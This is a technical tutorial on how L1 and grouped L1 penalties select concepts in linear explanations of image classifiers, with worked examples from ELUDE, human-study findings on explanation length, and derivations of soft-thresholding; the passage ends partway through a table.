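# L1 and grouped L1 penalties for choosing the concepts that explain a classifier

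## Linear concept explanations and the three ways to count their concepts

A linear concept explanation describes what an image classifier does in terms of things a person can see in the picture. The classifier is usually a neural network with millions of weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why it assigned an image to a class such as "bedroom". The explanation is a much smaller model fitted alongside the network. It has a list of concepts (human-readable properties of the input, such as "bed", "sky" or "striped") and a weight for each concept and class. For each class, it adds up the weights of the concepts in the picture. If the class with the highest total is usually the one the network chose, the weights are a possible account of what the network responds to.

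People can only read a linear concept explanation if it is short. The usual way to shorten it is to add a penalty during fitting that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The two common penalties, L1 and grouped L1, shorten different things, so it helps to define "short" first.

### The set-up

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into bedrooms, living rooms and streets. Explaining it requires a probe dataset, which is a set of photographs labeled with the concepts they contain. For each photograph $x$, the vector $a(x)$ has one entry per concept, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. If the concepts are bed, sofa, sky and car, a photograph of a bed against a bare wall has $a(x) = (1, 0, 0, 0)$.

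The weight matrix $W$ has one row per concept and one column per class:

| | bedroom | living room | street |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| sofa | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| sky | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The explanation's prediction is

$$s(x) = W^\top a(x) + b,$$

where $b$ holds one constant per class (all zero here) and the class with the highest score wins. The bed against the bare wall scores 3.0 for bedroom, −1.0 for living room and 0 for street. Put a sofa next to the bed and bedroom still wins, by 2.5 to 1.0, because a sofa is mild evidence against a bedroom.

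In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted this kind of model, with an L1 penalty, to a ResNet18 trained on Places365 (photographs in 365 scene classes). Their probe dataset was ADE20k, about 19,700 photographs with labels for objects and parts. They used the 112 concepts that occurred in at least 150 training images. When the network's task was only to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, six of the 112 concepts kept a non-zero weight: sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling.

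### Explaining a finished classifier, or building one

The same matrix also appears inside classifiers. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, defines a concept bottleneck model as one that first predicts concepts from the input and then computes the class from those concepts alone. The second step is often linear. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) expresses it as a weight matrix times the concept scores plus a constant, which is the formula above with a network's concept scores in place of yes/no labels.

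The builders of a bottleneck model train its last layer to predict the true labels and score it by accuracy. An explanation fitted afterwards has to reproduce a particular network's outputs, including its mistakes, so it is scored by fidelity, which measures how closely its outputs match the network's. Suppose the network labels a studio flat "bedroom" and the true label is "living room". An explanation that predicts "living room" loses fidelity even though the label is correct.

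The two methods also differ in how far their weights can be trusted. A bottleneck model uses its weights to produce the answer, whereas weights fitted afterwards only track the answer. The network could be responding to something that tends to appear with beds rather than to the beds themselves.

Fidelity can mean matching all of the network's scores on the probe images or, less strictly, matching only its top class. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two and suggests that developers who are debugging a model want the full scores, while end users may be content with the top class. *ELUDE* used the top class, and its six concepts matched 95.7% of the indoor/outdoor outputs. Because the probe images differ from the ones the network was trained on, *ELUDE* also fitted a linear layer on the network's own internal features to provide a ceiling for comparison. That layer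 matched 97.7%.

With 16 scene groups instead of two, the labelled concepts matched only 46.2% of outputs, against a ceiling of 78.0%. The 46.2% somewhat overstates how well the explanation works, because it matched 99% of the "home/hotel" outputs and none in seven of the 16 groups. In later work, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that concepts chosen in advance may lack the predictive power the task needs. They instead extract concepts from the network's own features and then name them.

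### Concepts per class, in total and per decision

How many concepts does the explanation in the table use?

Each class's column has two non-zero weights, so the number of concepts per class is two. The average of this number over classes is called the number of effective concepts (NEC), which Srivastava and colleagues introduced. All four concepts have a non-zero weight for at least one class, so the number of total concepts is four. The number of concepts per decision depends on the picture. It is one for the photograph of the bed against the wall, where only "bed" adds anything to any score, and two when the sofa is in view.

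Which number matters depends on the reader. Someone who wants the rule for bedrooms needs only the concepts in one column. An auditor who has to understand the whole classifier, or pay annotators to label new photographs, cares about the total. Someone disputing a single output cares about the concepts behind that output.

Counting concepts per decision requires a convention. An absent concept adds nothing when concepts are yes/no labels, but with continuous scores almost every concept with a non-zero weight adds a little, so the count needs a cut-off. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) counts how many concepts it takes to reach 0.9 of an image's original class score. De Santis and colleagues propose a "number of contributing concepts", which extends NEC to single decisions.

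The counts constrain each other only loosely. If each of 365 classes uses five concepts, the total could be as low as five, if every class uses the same ones, or as high as 1,825, if no two classes share any and the concept list is long enough. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) reports this problem in practice, where sparse weights gave each class a small set of concepts but barely affected the total across classes. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (2024) uses separate words, "sparsity" for a single image and "parsimony" for the dataset, and shows by example that an explanation can have either one without the other.

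Most papers distinguish these counts less carefully, and a claim that an explanation is sparse means little unless the reader knows which count is low. "Sparse" may refer to the weights, but *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) uses it for the share of concepts that are inactive for an image. An L1 penalty on the weights does not directly produce this per-image sparsity. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) objects that the penalty switches a concept off for a whole class or for all images, when the aim was to choose concepts for each image.

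### Why limit the count at all

Using more concepts generally improves the match, but limiting their number makes an explanation easier to read. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, print an explanation of one "bedroom" output that combines 37 concepts, from +4.2 for bed down to −0.1 for flower, even with an L1 penalty. Explanations are much harder to read without a penalty. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compared sparse and dense last layers. The dense layer was more accurate on ImageNet (74.09% against 71.95%) and on Places365 (48.25% against 43.68%), but its ten largest contributions explained almost none of a decision. In the paper's toy poodle example, the rest came from a "sum of 4512 other features". The accuracy lost by using a short list also depends on the concepts, since De Santis and colleagues report higher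 accuracy than earlier bottleneck models at the same sparsity.

Bottleneck models have another reason, and it has nothing to do with human patience. Suppose each "concept" score is just a random mixture of the network's $d$ internal features. Srivastava and colleagues prove that a linear layer on $k$ such scores can imitate any linear classifier $w$ on the original features with an expected squared error of at most

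$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

and zero for $k \ge d$. (Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, unrelated to the penalty strength.) Enough random directions span the whole feature space, so a long list of meaningless concepts can be as accurate as a list of good ones. The field calls this information leakage, and a low NEC is a way to hold it down. The theorem does not carry over directly to explanations fitted on human yes/no labels, which are not mixtures of the network's features.

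#### The study behind the number 32

Most papers take their figure for human limits from *Overlooked Factors*, a 2023 paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR. *Overlooked Factors* recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Most knew little about machine learning (they rated their experience at 2.5 out of 5 on average). Each person worked with one kind of explanation, which used either 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example photographs per class with no concepts. Fifty people got the 32-concept version and 25 got each of the others.

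In the concept groups, a participant looked at a photograph, ticked the concepts that were present, watched the scores of four scene classes update, and guessed which class the model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation and the model gave the same class, so ticking every concept correctly would have guaranteed the right answer.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | example photographs |
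|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Accuracy at predicting the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

(For the concept groups, accuracy refers to the class that the participants' ticks put on top.)

Longer lists took people more time and made them miss more concepts, but did not make them noticeably worse at predicting the model. The accuracies for 8, 16 and 32 concepts lie within two points of each other, with standard deviations above 20 points. People in the 32-concept group saw five photographs each instead of the ten shown to the others, because the full set had proved too long and overwhelming.

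The ceiling comes from another part of the study, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model and asked which they would prefer. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. The paper concludes that people prefer fewer than 32 concepts, but "32 or fewer" is closer to the data because a fifth of participants chose 32. Nobody did the prediction task with more than 32 concepts, so the limit rests on the stated preferences of lay people who had just seen a particular trade-off curve. The paper notes that developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations.

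It also limits the total number of concepts. The researchers adjusted the penalty until the whole explanation used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the four classes shared one list of concepts. In the practice example, one class used eight concepts from the list and another used two. An explanation with 30 concepts per class and hundreds in total would exceed this limit, though it could easily be described as meeting it.

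#### Later evidence

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still takes 32 as a strict upper bound and reports that most of its own explanations have eight concepts or fewer. It adds that accuracy was highest with eight, which is true of the averages, but a gap of about one point is weak evidence. Other papers argue from psychology, such as *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), which cites the small number of items that people can hold in working memory.

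Newer human studies mostly address the question indirectly. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants read justifications for a meeting schedule and preferred the shorter ones, more strongly when the difference in length was larger. This supports the general preference for shorter explanations, though in a setting without images or weights. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave bottleneck models to 12 people with dermatology expertise and to 104 lay people playing blackjack. The models improved the alignment between human and machine decisions without a significant gain in task accuracy. They did not vary the number of concepts, so their result is evidence about whether concept explanations help, not how long they should be.

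The most useful qualification comes from Panousis and Marcos, who showed 50 participants 30 images each, with the active concepts and their contributions, and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. Trust rose with "Clarity", the harmonic mean of sparsity, accuracy and precision (the share of active concepts that are in the picture). Once the analysis controlled for Clarity, sparsity did not significantly predict trust ($\beta = 0.0012$, $p = 0.993$). The number of concepts may still matter, because sparsity is part of Clarity and the regression used aggregate trust scores. But precision alone correlated with trust at 0.94, while sparsity alone correlated only moderately, which suggests that a short explanation does not earn trust if its concepts are wrong.

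### From a count to a penalty

Suppose, then, that someone wants the best explanation with at most $k$ total concepts. Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the network's output on probe image $x_i$ and $L$ for a loss that grows as the explanation departs from it. The problem is

$$\min_{W,\,b} \sum_i L\big(\hat{y}_i,\; W^\top a(x_i) + b\big) \quad \text{subject to at most } k \text{ non-zero rows in } W.$$

A limit on concepts per class constrains the number of non-zero entries in each column. Either way, fitting the model is easy once the concepts are fixed, but choosing them is hard. The direct method is to fit a model for every possible subset and keep the best. The 112 concepts of *ELUDE* have about 2.4 billion subsets of six and about $9.5 \times 10^{18}$ subsets of 16, and searching all the subsets of 16 would take about 300 million years at a thousand fits per second.

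Gradient descent, the usual way to fit large models, does not help minimise the number of non-zero weights. Shrinking a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 does not change this count, so the count does not indicate which way to move until a weight reaches zero. For this reason, Ramaswamy and colleagues call selecting concepts the trickiest part of their optimisation in *UFO*, and use a grouped penalty instead.

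The replacement drops the constraint and adds a cost that changes smoothly enough to follow:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \sum_i L\big(\hat{y}_i,\; W^\top a(x_i) + b\big) + \lambda P(W).$$

For the L1 penalty, $P(W)$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. For the grouped L1 penalty, it is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the concepts' rows. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much $P(W)$ counts in the objective. With a standard loss such as logistic regression's, the objective is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Ramaswamy and colleagues fit each linear model in *Overlooked Factors* in less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

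The drawback of a penalty is that it does not set the number of concepts directly. One chooses $\lambda$, fits the model and counts the concepts that keep nonzero weights, which is how the human study arrived at its 8, 16 and 32. If 16 concepts remain, they may differ from the 16 that an exhaustive search would have picked, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights, which is only a proxy for the number of concepts.

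## How the L1 penalty removes concepts class by class

Written out weight by weight, the objective with an L1 penalty is

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \sum_i L\big(\hat{y}_i,\; W^\top a(x_i) + b\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_{j} \lvert W_{jc} \rvert ,$$

where $W_{jc}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $c$. Every unit of weight, positive or negative, costs $\lambda$, so a weight is worth having only if it lowers the first term, the mismatch with the network's outputs, by more than it costs. The constants in $b$ usually carry no cost, because nobody has to read them as concepts. *Predictive analysis methods for human microbiome data with application to Parkinson's disease*, for example, uses the same penalty and leaves the constants out of it.

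It is easiest to see why the L1 penalty can set weights to exactly zero, instead of just making them small, by looking at a single weight.

### Soft-thresholding

Take one class, and let the mismatch be half the squared error between the explanation's score and the network's score for that class. Suppose also that the concepts are uncorrelated across the probe photographs. Put the concept values in a matrix $X$, with one row per photograph and one column per concept, and center and rescale the columns so that $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix. With the network's centered scores in $y$ and the class's column of $W$ written as $w$,

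$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w - z \rVert^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad z = X^\top y.$$

The entries of $z$ are the weights that fit best without a penalty. The concepts no longer interact, so each weight has its own small problem:

$$\min_{w}\; \tfrac{1}{2}(w - z)^2 + \lambda \lvert w \rvert .$$

For positive $w$ the slope of this cost is $w - z + \lambda$, which is zero at $w = z - \lambda$. That solution is positive only if $z$ is larger than $\lambda$. For negative $w$ the same argument gives $w = z + \lambda$, which requires $z$ to be below $-\lambda$. If $z$ lies anywhere between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the cost rises in both directions from zero, so zero is the best weight. The three cases combine into

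$$w = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max(\lvert z \rvert - \lambda,\; 0),$$

which statisticians call soft-thresholding.

With $\lambda = 1.5$, the L1 penalty shrinks a weight of 2.0 to 0.5. The objective is then 1.875, compared with 2.0 for dropping the concept and 3.0 for leaving the weight at 2.0. A weight of 1.4 shrinks to 0, where the objective is 0.98. Shrinking it only to 0.1 would give 0.995.

A squared penalty, known as ridge, shrinks weights without removing them. If the penalty is $\lambda w^2$, the best weight is $z/(1 + 2\lambda)$, as Tibshirani and Wasserman show in their lecture notes, *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*. With $\lambda = 1.5$, this also turns 2.0 into 0.5, but it turns 1.4 into 0.35. The ridge penalty increases at a rate proportional to the weight, so the rate approaches zero as the weight does, and a nonzero $z$ always keeps some weight. The L1 penalty increases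 at the rate $\lambda$ however small the weight is. As Tibshirani (1996) explains in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, ridge multiplies each weight by a constant factor, while the L1 penalty, or lasso, moves it a constant distance toward zero and stops there.

The table compares the two with a third penalty, which adds $\lambda$ for each non-zero weight, whatever its size. This third penalty is the closest to what someone counting concepts wants.

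| Weight without a penalty | Flat cost per concept | L1 | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −1.8 | −1.8 | −0.3 | −0.45 |

(All three columns use $\lambda = 1.5$.)

The flat cost leaves the surviving weights at full size, while L1 shrinks them, but under the flat cost a weight jumps from 0 to full size when $z$ passes $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, about 1.73. If slightly different photographs move $z$ from 1.70 to 1.75, the flat cost takes the weight from 0 to 1.75, while L1 takes it from 0.20 to 0.25. Tibshirani objected to choosing subsets directly because small changes in the data could produce very different models. The flat cost is also harder to minimize because it is not convex. Tibshirani and Wasserman consider penalties that raise each weight's size to a power $p$. These penalties produce zeros only if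 $p$ is at most 1 and are convex only if $p$ is at least 1, so L1 is the only one that does both.

The L1 penalty can select the same variables as a direct search over subsets. On prostate cancer data with eight clinical measures, Tibshirani's lasso and a best-subset search chose the same three.

### When a weight stays at zero

Real concepts are correlated (beds tend to come with walls), and the mismatch is usually cross-entropy, which penalises the explanation for giving a low probability to the class the network chose. Soft-thresholding then no longer gives the answer in one step, but the argument about slopes still works. Let $g_{jc}$ be the gradient of the mismatch with respect to $W_{jc}$, that is, how fast the mismatch changes as that weight increases. At the solution,

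$$W_{jc} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \lvert g_{jc} \rvert \le \lambda, \qquad\quad W_{jc} \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; g_{jc} = -\lambda \operatorname{sign}(W_{jc}).$$

A weight stays at zero as long as the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, evaluated at zero, is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value, because moving the weight would increase the penalty at least as much as it reduced the loss. Tibshirani and Wasserman derive this condition for squared error, and it holds for any smooth convex loss.

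For yes/no concepts and cross-entropy, the gradient is a count of photographs:

$$g_{jc} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{concept } j \text{ present}} \big(p_{ic} - y_{ic}\big),$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the explanation's probability for class $c$ on photograph $i$, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 if the network chose that class and 0 otherwise. Among the photographs that contain the concept, this is the number the explanation expects to be in the class minus the number the network put there.

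Suppose $\lambda = 100$ and "sky" has no weight for "workplace". Among the photographs with sky in them, the explanation expects 340 workplaces and the network found 90. The surplus of 250 is more than 100, so "sky" gets a negative weight. Fitting pushes that weight down until the surplus is exactly 100 and then stops. This is shrinkage again: a surviving concept is left with a miscount of $\lambda$ photographs that a larger weight could have removed. Had the surplus been 80 to begin with, "sky" would have stayed out of the column. (Since the sum covers only photographs that contain the concept, frequent concepts reach the threshold more easily.)

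Under this condition, a rare class can lose all its concepts. If the constants carry no penalty, the explanation predicts each class as often in total as the network does, so no concept's surplus or shortfall for a class can exceed the number of photographs the network assigned to that class. If the network assigned 80 photographs to "bowling alley" and $\lambda$ is 100, the bowling-alley column is empty, even if all 80 contain bowling pins and no other photograph does.

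When concepts are correlated, shrinkage is less regular than the table suggests. Tibshirani and Wasserman point out that an individual weight can be larger than in an unpenalised fit on the same selected concepts, although the sum of the absolute weights is always smaller.

### A separate choice for each class

The penalty is a sum over single weights, so it can be split into one sum per column. The amount a concept adds to the penalty in one class therefore does not depend on whether another class already uses it. Adding a weight of 0.5 for "bed" to the living-room column raises the penalty by $0.5\lambda$, whether the bedroom column already uses "bed" or no other column does. If three classes each use one concept with a weight of 1.0, the penalty is $3\lambda$ whether they all use "bed" or use "bed", "sofa" and "sky" respectively, although the reader has three concepts to learn in the second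 case and only one in the first.

The bedroom, living-room and street example shows the effect on the counts. Treat its weights as the unpenalised fit, with squared error and uncorrelated, rescaled concepts, and apply soft-thresholding with $\lambda = 1$:

| | bedroom | living room | street |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 3.0 → 2.0 | −1.0 → 0 | 0 |
| sofa | −0.5 → 0 | 2.0 → 1.0 | 0 |
| sky | 0 | 0 | 2.0 → 1.0 |
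| car | 0 | 0 | 1.5 → 0.5 |

The penalty has removed "bed" from living rooms and "sofa" from bedrooms, which lowers the average number of concepts per class from 2 to 1.33. An auditor still has to read a list of four concepts, because a concept leaves the explanation only when its weight reaches zero in every class separately.

#### One against the rest, or all classes together

One of the two common ways to fit an explanation with several classes is one-against-the-rest fitting, which trains a yes/no model for each class, such as bedroom or not bedroom. With an L1 penalty, these models are independent problems, so fitting the bedroom and street columns separately gives the same matrix as fitting them together.

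A joint fit uses the softmax function, which turns all the scores for a photograph into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_{ic} = \frac{\exp(s_{ic})}{\sum_{m} \exp(s_{im})},$$

where $s_{ic}$ is the explanation's score for class $c$ on photograph $i$. The penalty still splits by class, but the mismatch does not, because raising the bedroom score lowers the probability of everything else. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, give fast algorithms for both the two-class and the joint model.

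Simon, Friedman and Hastie (2013), in *A Blockwise Descent Algorithm for Group-penalized Multiresponse and Multinomial Regression*, warn that even when the classes are fitted together, the L1 penalty can give each class a very different set of non-zero weights, and so different concepts. They therefore use a grouped penalty, which other researchers had recently proposed, and contribute a fast algorithm for fitting models with it.

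When all classes are fitted jointly, a concept with zero weight for a class can still affect that class's probability. Simon and colleagues show that adding the same number to a concept's weight in every class leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged. The rows (2, −1, −1) and (3, 0, 0) therefore give identical predictions, but their L1 penalties are $4\lambda$ and $3\lambda$, so the penalized fit selects the second. If that is the row for "bed" and the 3 is its weight for "bedroom", a bed still makes "street" less likely, despite the zero weight there, because it raises the bedroom score. In a one-against-the-rest fit, the street model has no bedroom score, so "bed" needs a negative weight to have that effect.

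### The penalty strength is a price

A class keeps a concept only if the concept's weight improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds, which is $\lambda$ times the weight's absolute value. The same $\lambda$ can therefore leave one class's column with a dozen concepts and another's with none. In the bedroom example, raising $\lambda$ to 2 leaves "bed" with a weight of 1.0 for bedrooms and sets every weight in the other two columns to zero.

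Tibshirani's original version of the lasso capped the sum of the absolute weights instead of penalizing it. The two versions are equivalent, since every cap corresponds to some $\lambda$ that depends on the data, and neither sets a limit on the number of nonzero weights.

*Multiclass sparse logistic regression on 20newgroups*, an example from the software library scikit-learn, shows how widely the counts can vary. It fits L1-penalised models to 4,500 posts from 20 internet discussion groups, using 130,107 text features and the same penalty setting for both kinds of fit. These models predict the true labels from text, so they are not concept explanations, but the penalty works in the same way.

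| | One against the rest | Joint softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest features in a class | 190 | 87 |
| Most features in a class | 816 | 726 |
| Average per class | 432 | 249 |
| Test accuracy | 59.6% | 64.4% |

(The counts come from the published percentages.)

Under the joint fit, one discussion group has more than eight times as many features as another. To save time, the example stops after three to five passes over the data, before the fits converge, so longer training would change the exact numbers. The columns are also only roughly comparable, because the same $\lambda$ is not quite equivalent in two different losses.

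One-against-the-rest fitting treats each class as a separate problem, so a person who wants the same number of concepts for every class can set a different $\lambda$ for each. A joint fit also allows a different $\lambda$ for each class, but changing it for one class can alter the concepts chosen for the others.

### ELUDE's scene classifier

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy et al., 2022) is a good test of how the L1 penalty removes concepts because it uses the same method to explain a ResNet18 scene classifier with 2, 16 and 365 classes. It randomly divides the ADE20k photographs into 11,839 for fitting the explanation, 3,947 for tuning it and 3,947 for measuring how often it matches the classifier's predictions. The weights come from scikit-learn's logistic regression with an L1 penalty and the liblinear solver.

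The solver determines whether the classes are fitted jointly or separately. The 16-group explanation in *ELUDE* was in practice 16 separate yes/no models, although its objective, a single cross-entropy, suggests a joint fit. Its solver, liblinear, was limited to one-against-the-rest schemes, according to the documentation from around that time, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*. Anyone repeating the work today would have to request separate models explicitly. According to the current page, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, liblinear raises an error when there are three or more classes unless the user wraps it in a one-against-the-rest procedure, and the other solver that supports L1, saga, fits the joint model.

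#### Indoors or outdoors

With two classes, one column of weights is enough, since evidence for one class is evidence against the other. Concepts per class and total concepts are then the same number. The six concepts that matched 95.7% of the network's outputs had these weights:

| Evidence for | Concepts and weights |
|---|---|
| outdoors | sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44), building (+0.87) |
| indoors | floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32), ceiling (−0.61) |

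A reader can work through this explanation by hand. Leaving the constant aside, a street with sky, a tree and a building scores +4.45, and a room with a floor, a wall and a ceiling scores −3.52. Adding a window with sky in it raises the room's score to −1.38, which is still indoors. The explanation uses only the presence of a tree, not its location, so a tree outside the window raises the score to +0.06, close to the boundary for an outdoor scene.

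#### Sixteen scene groups

Across the 16 scene groups, 29 of the 112 concepts remained in total. The explanation recovered 46.2% of the network's outputs overall, but this share varied widely between groups. The table shows a selection of the results, with up to five of the strongest concepts and the share recovered for each group.

| Scene group | Strongest concepts | Outputs recovered |
|---|---|---|
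| home/hotel | bed, sky, sink, person, tree | 99.0% |
| commercial buildings/towns | building, skyscraper, wall, floor, sidewalk | 93.5% |
| water/ice/snow | wall, building, floor, mountain, road | 60.6% |
| workplace | sky, tree, bed, building | 14.2% |
| shopping/dining | sky, shelf, person, tree, windowpane | 12.4% |
| indoor transport | sky, tree, seat | 0.0% |
| indoor cultural | sky, tree | 0.0% |
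| indoor sports/leisure | sky | 0.0% |
| industrial/construction | floor, wall | 0.0% |

Only the first three groups get above 50%. If every group counted equally, the average would be 20.9%, less than half the headline figure.

The column for indoor sports and leisure contains only "sky", with a negative weight. This makes sense because a photograph with sky in it is probably not of a gym, but the weight can only lower the group's score. A photograph without sky gets just the column's constant, so the explanation can predict the group only when every other group scores below that constant. This never happened for any test photograph that the network had assigned to the group.

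Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the imbalance of ADE20k may be responsible, since it has more photographs of groups like home/hotel. The entry condition shows how. They set scikit-learn's parameter $C$, the inverse of the penalty strength, to 0.01, which corresponds to $\lambda = 100$ when the mismatch is a sum over photographs. They chose this value from a curve of fidelity against the number of non-zero weights. A concept therefore needed a miscount of more than 100 photographs to enter a group's column. That would be easy for "bed" in a group the network outputs thousands of times, but hard for any concept in a group it outputs a few hundred times.

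Missing concepts may matter as much as missing photographs. A list of common objects and parts might contain little that separates a museum from a theater, and no value of $\lambda$ can select a concept that is not on the list. The results do not distinguish between these two causes. Lowering $\lambda$ for only the failing groups would have been an informative check, and it is easy to do with one-against-the-rest fitting.

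Liblinear penalises the constant as well as the concept weights, which may also affect these columns. A rare group needs a strongly negative constant. When the penalty keeps the constant closer to zero, negative weights on common concepts such as "wall" and "floor" can partly compensate. This could partly explain why some of the concepts are listed for the failing groups.

The groups share concepts, although sharing does not lower the penalty. Eight groups have fewer than five concepts, so their full columns are known. Together they have 19 non-zero weights but only eight different concepts, mostly sky, tree, wall and floor. These concepts are common in the photographs and separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones, which is useful for nearly every group. The overlap comes from the data, and a probe dataset with more specialised concepts could produce much less overlap.

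#### All 365 scenes

For the full classifier, Ramaswamy and colleagues used a longer list of 660 concepts and a weaker penalty ($C = 0.1$, or $\lambda = 10$). Some columns became much more specific. The six strongest concepts for "jail cell" were grille door, bar, painting, sink, bed and sky, and those for "auditorium" were seat, stage, painting, piano, spotlight and cabinet. But sky, floor, building, tree and person were still among the ten strongest concepts for many scenes.

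The unevenness remained too. The network output 121 of the scenes more than 25 times each on ADE20k, and the explanation never predicted 46 of them. It recovered more than 80% of the outputs for eight scenes, all of them familiar places such as bedrooms, kitchens and highways. (On two bird classifiers the labelled concepts matched less than 30% of outputs.)

To account for what the concepts miss, *ELUDE* keeps the concepts' weights fixed and adds a second linear model that is low-rank, meaning it can use only a few directions in the network's internal features. On the 16 groups, four directions raised the match above 70% and eight raised it above 75%. But the directions are unnamed, so a person has to look at the photographs that activate each one and guess what it represents.

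## How the grouped L1 penalty removes a concept from every class at once

The L1 penalty in *ELUDE* did not encourage its 16 scene groups to share concepts. A grouped L1 penalty does, because it depends on the length of a concept's whole row of weights, and a weight for a second class adds little length to a row that is already long.

### From groups of inputs to groups of classes

The grouped L1 penalty comes from regression with a single output. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, studied regressions in which one measured property takes up several columns of the data. For instance, a wall's material might be brick, wood, tile or plaster, which a statistician would code as three yes/no columns. Someone deciding whether to pay for measuring the material needs a model that keeps or drops all three columns together. The ordinary lasso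 penalises each column's weight separately. Yuan and Lin point out that it often keeps more properties than necessary, and that coding the same property differently can change which ones it keeps. They instead penalised the length of each property's vector of weights, a formula they credit to Bakin (1999).

Obozinski, Taskar and Jordan, in *Multi-task Feature Selection*, applied the same formula to a different grouping, in which each group contains the weights of one input across several prediction tasks. In one test, they compared the grouped penalty with separate L1 penalties for recognising six skin diseases from 33 symptoms, coded as 99 yes/no features. They used training sets of 10 to 200 cases. The two methods did equally well on the smallest and largest sets, but at around 50 cases the grouped penalty reduced the error by up to 20%. The test measured how well the models predicted true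 labels, so it shows that sharing features can help when data is scarce, but it is little evidence about fidelity. They developed the idea further in *Joint covariate selection and joint subspace selection for multiple classification problems* (2009).

In a linear concept explanation the inputs are concepts and the tasks are classes, so each group is a row of $W$:

$$P(W) = \sum_j \lVert W_{j\cdot} \rVert_2 = \sum_j \sqrt{\sum_c W_{jc}^2}.$$

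Machine-learning papers, such as Liu, Ji and Ye's *Multi-Task Feature Learning Via Efficient ℓ2,1-Norm Minimization* (2009), often call this the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm of $W$. Yuan and Lin also multiply each group's length by the square root of the group's size. Here each group is a row of $W$ with one weight per class, so the factor is the same for every row and can be absorbed into $\lambda$. If $W$ has only one column, each row's length is the absolute value of its single weight, so the penalty is the ordinary L1 penalty.

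Suppose "bed" has a weight of 3.0 for bedrooms and zero for every other class. Adding a weight of 0.5 for living rooms lengthens its row from 3.0 to 3.04, which raises the penalty by $0.04\lambda$. If no class used "bed" yet, the same 0.5 would raise the penalty by $0.5\lambda$. Under the L1 penalty, the increase is $0.5\lambda$ in both cases. Similarly, if three classes each use one concept with a weight of 1.0, the grouped penalty is $1.73\lambda$ when they all use "bed" and $3\lambda$ when each uses a different concept.

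### The row update

With squared error and the uncorrelated, rescaled concepts used earlier for soft-thresholding, each concept's row can be fitted separately:

$$\min_{w}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert .$$

Here $w$ and $z$ are rows with one entry per class, and $z$ is the row that fits best without a penalty. As long as $w$ is not zero, the gradient of its length is $w/\lVert w \rVert$, a vector of length 1 in the direction of $w$. Setting the gradient of the whole cost to zero gives

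$$w - z + \lambda \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\lVert w \rVert}\Big)\, w = z .$$

So $w$ points in the same direction as $z$. Taking lengths on both sides gives $\lVert w \rVert + \lambda = \lVert z \rVert$, which means the penalised row is shorter than the unpenalised one by exactly $\lambda$. That is possible only if $\lVert z \rVert$ is larger than $\lambda$. Otherwise the best row is zero, and the two cases combine into

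$$w = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\lVert z \rVert},\; 0\Big)\, z .$$

This is soft-thresholding applied to the length of the row. With $\lambda = 1$, the example explanation changes as follows:

| | bedroom | living room | street | row length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 3.0 → 2.05 | −1.0 → −0.68 | 0 | 3.16 → 2.16 |
| sofa | −0.5 → −0.26 | 2.0 → 1.03 | 0 | 2.06 → 1.06 |
| sky | 0 | 0 | 2.0 → 1.0 | 2.0 → 1.0 |
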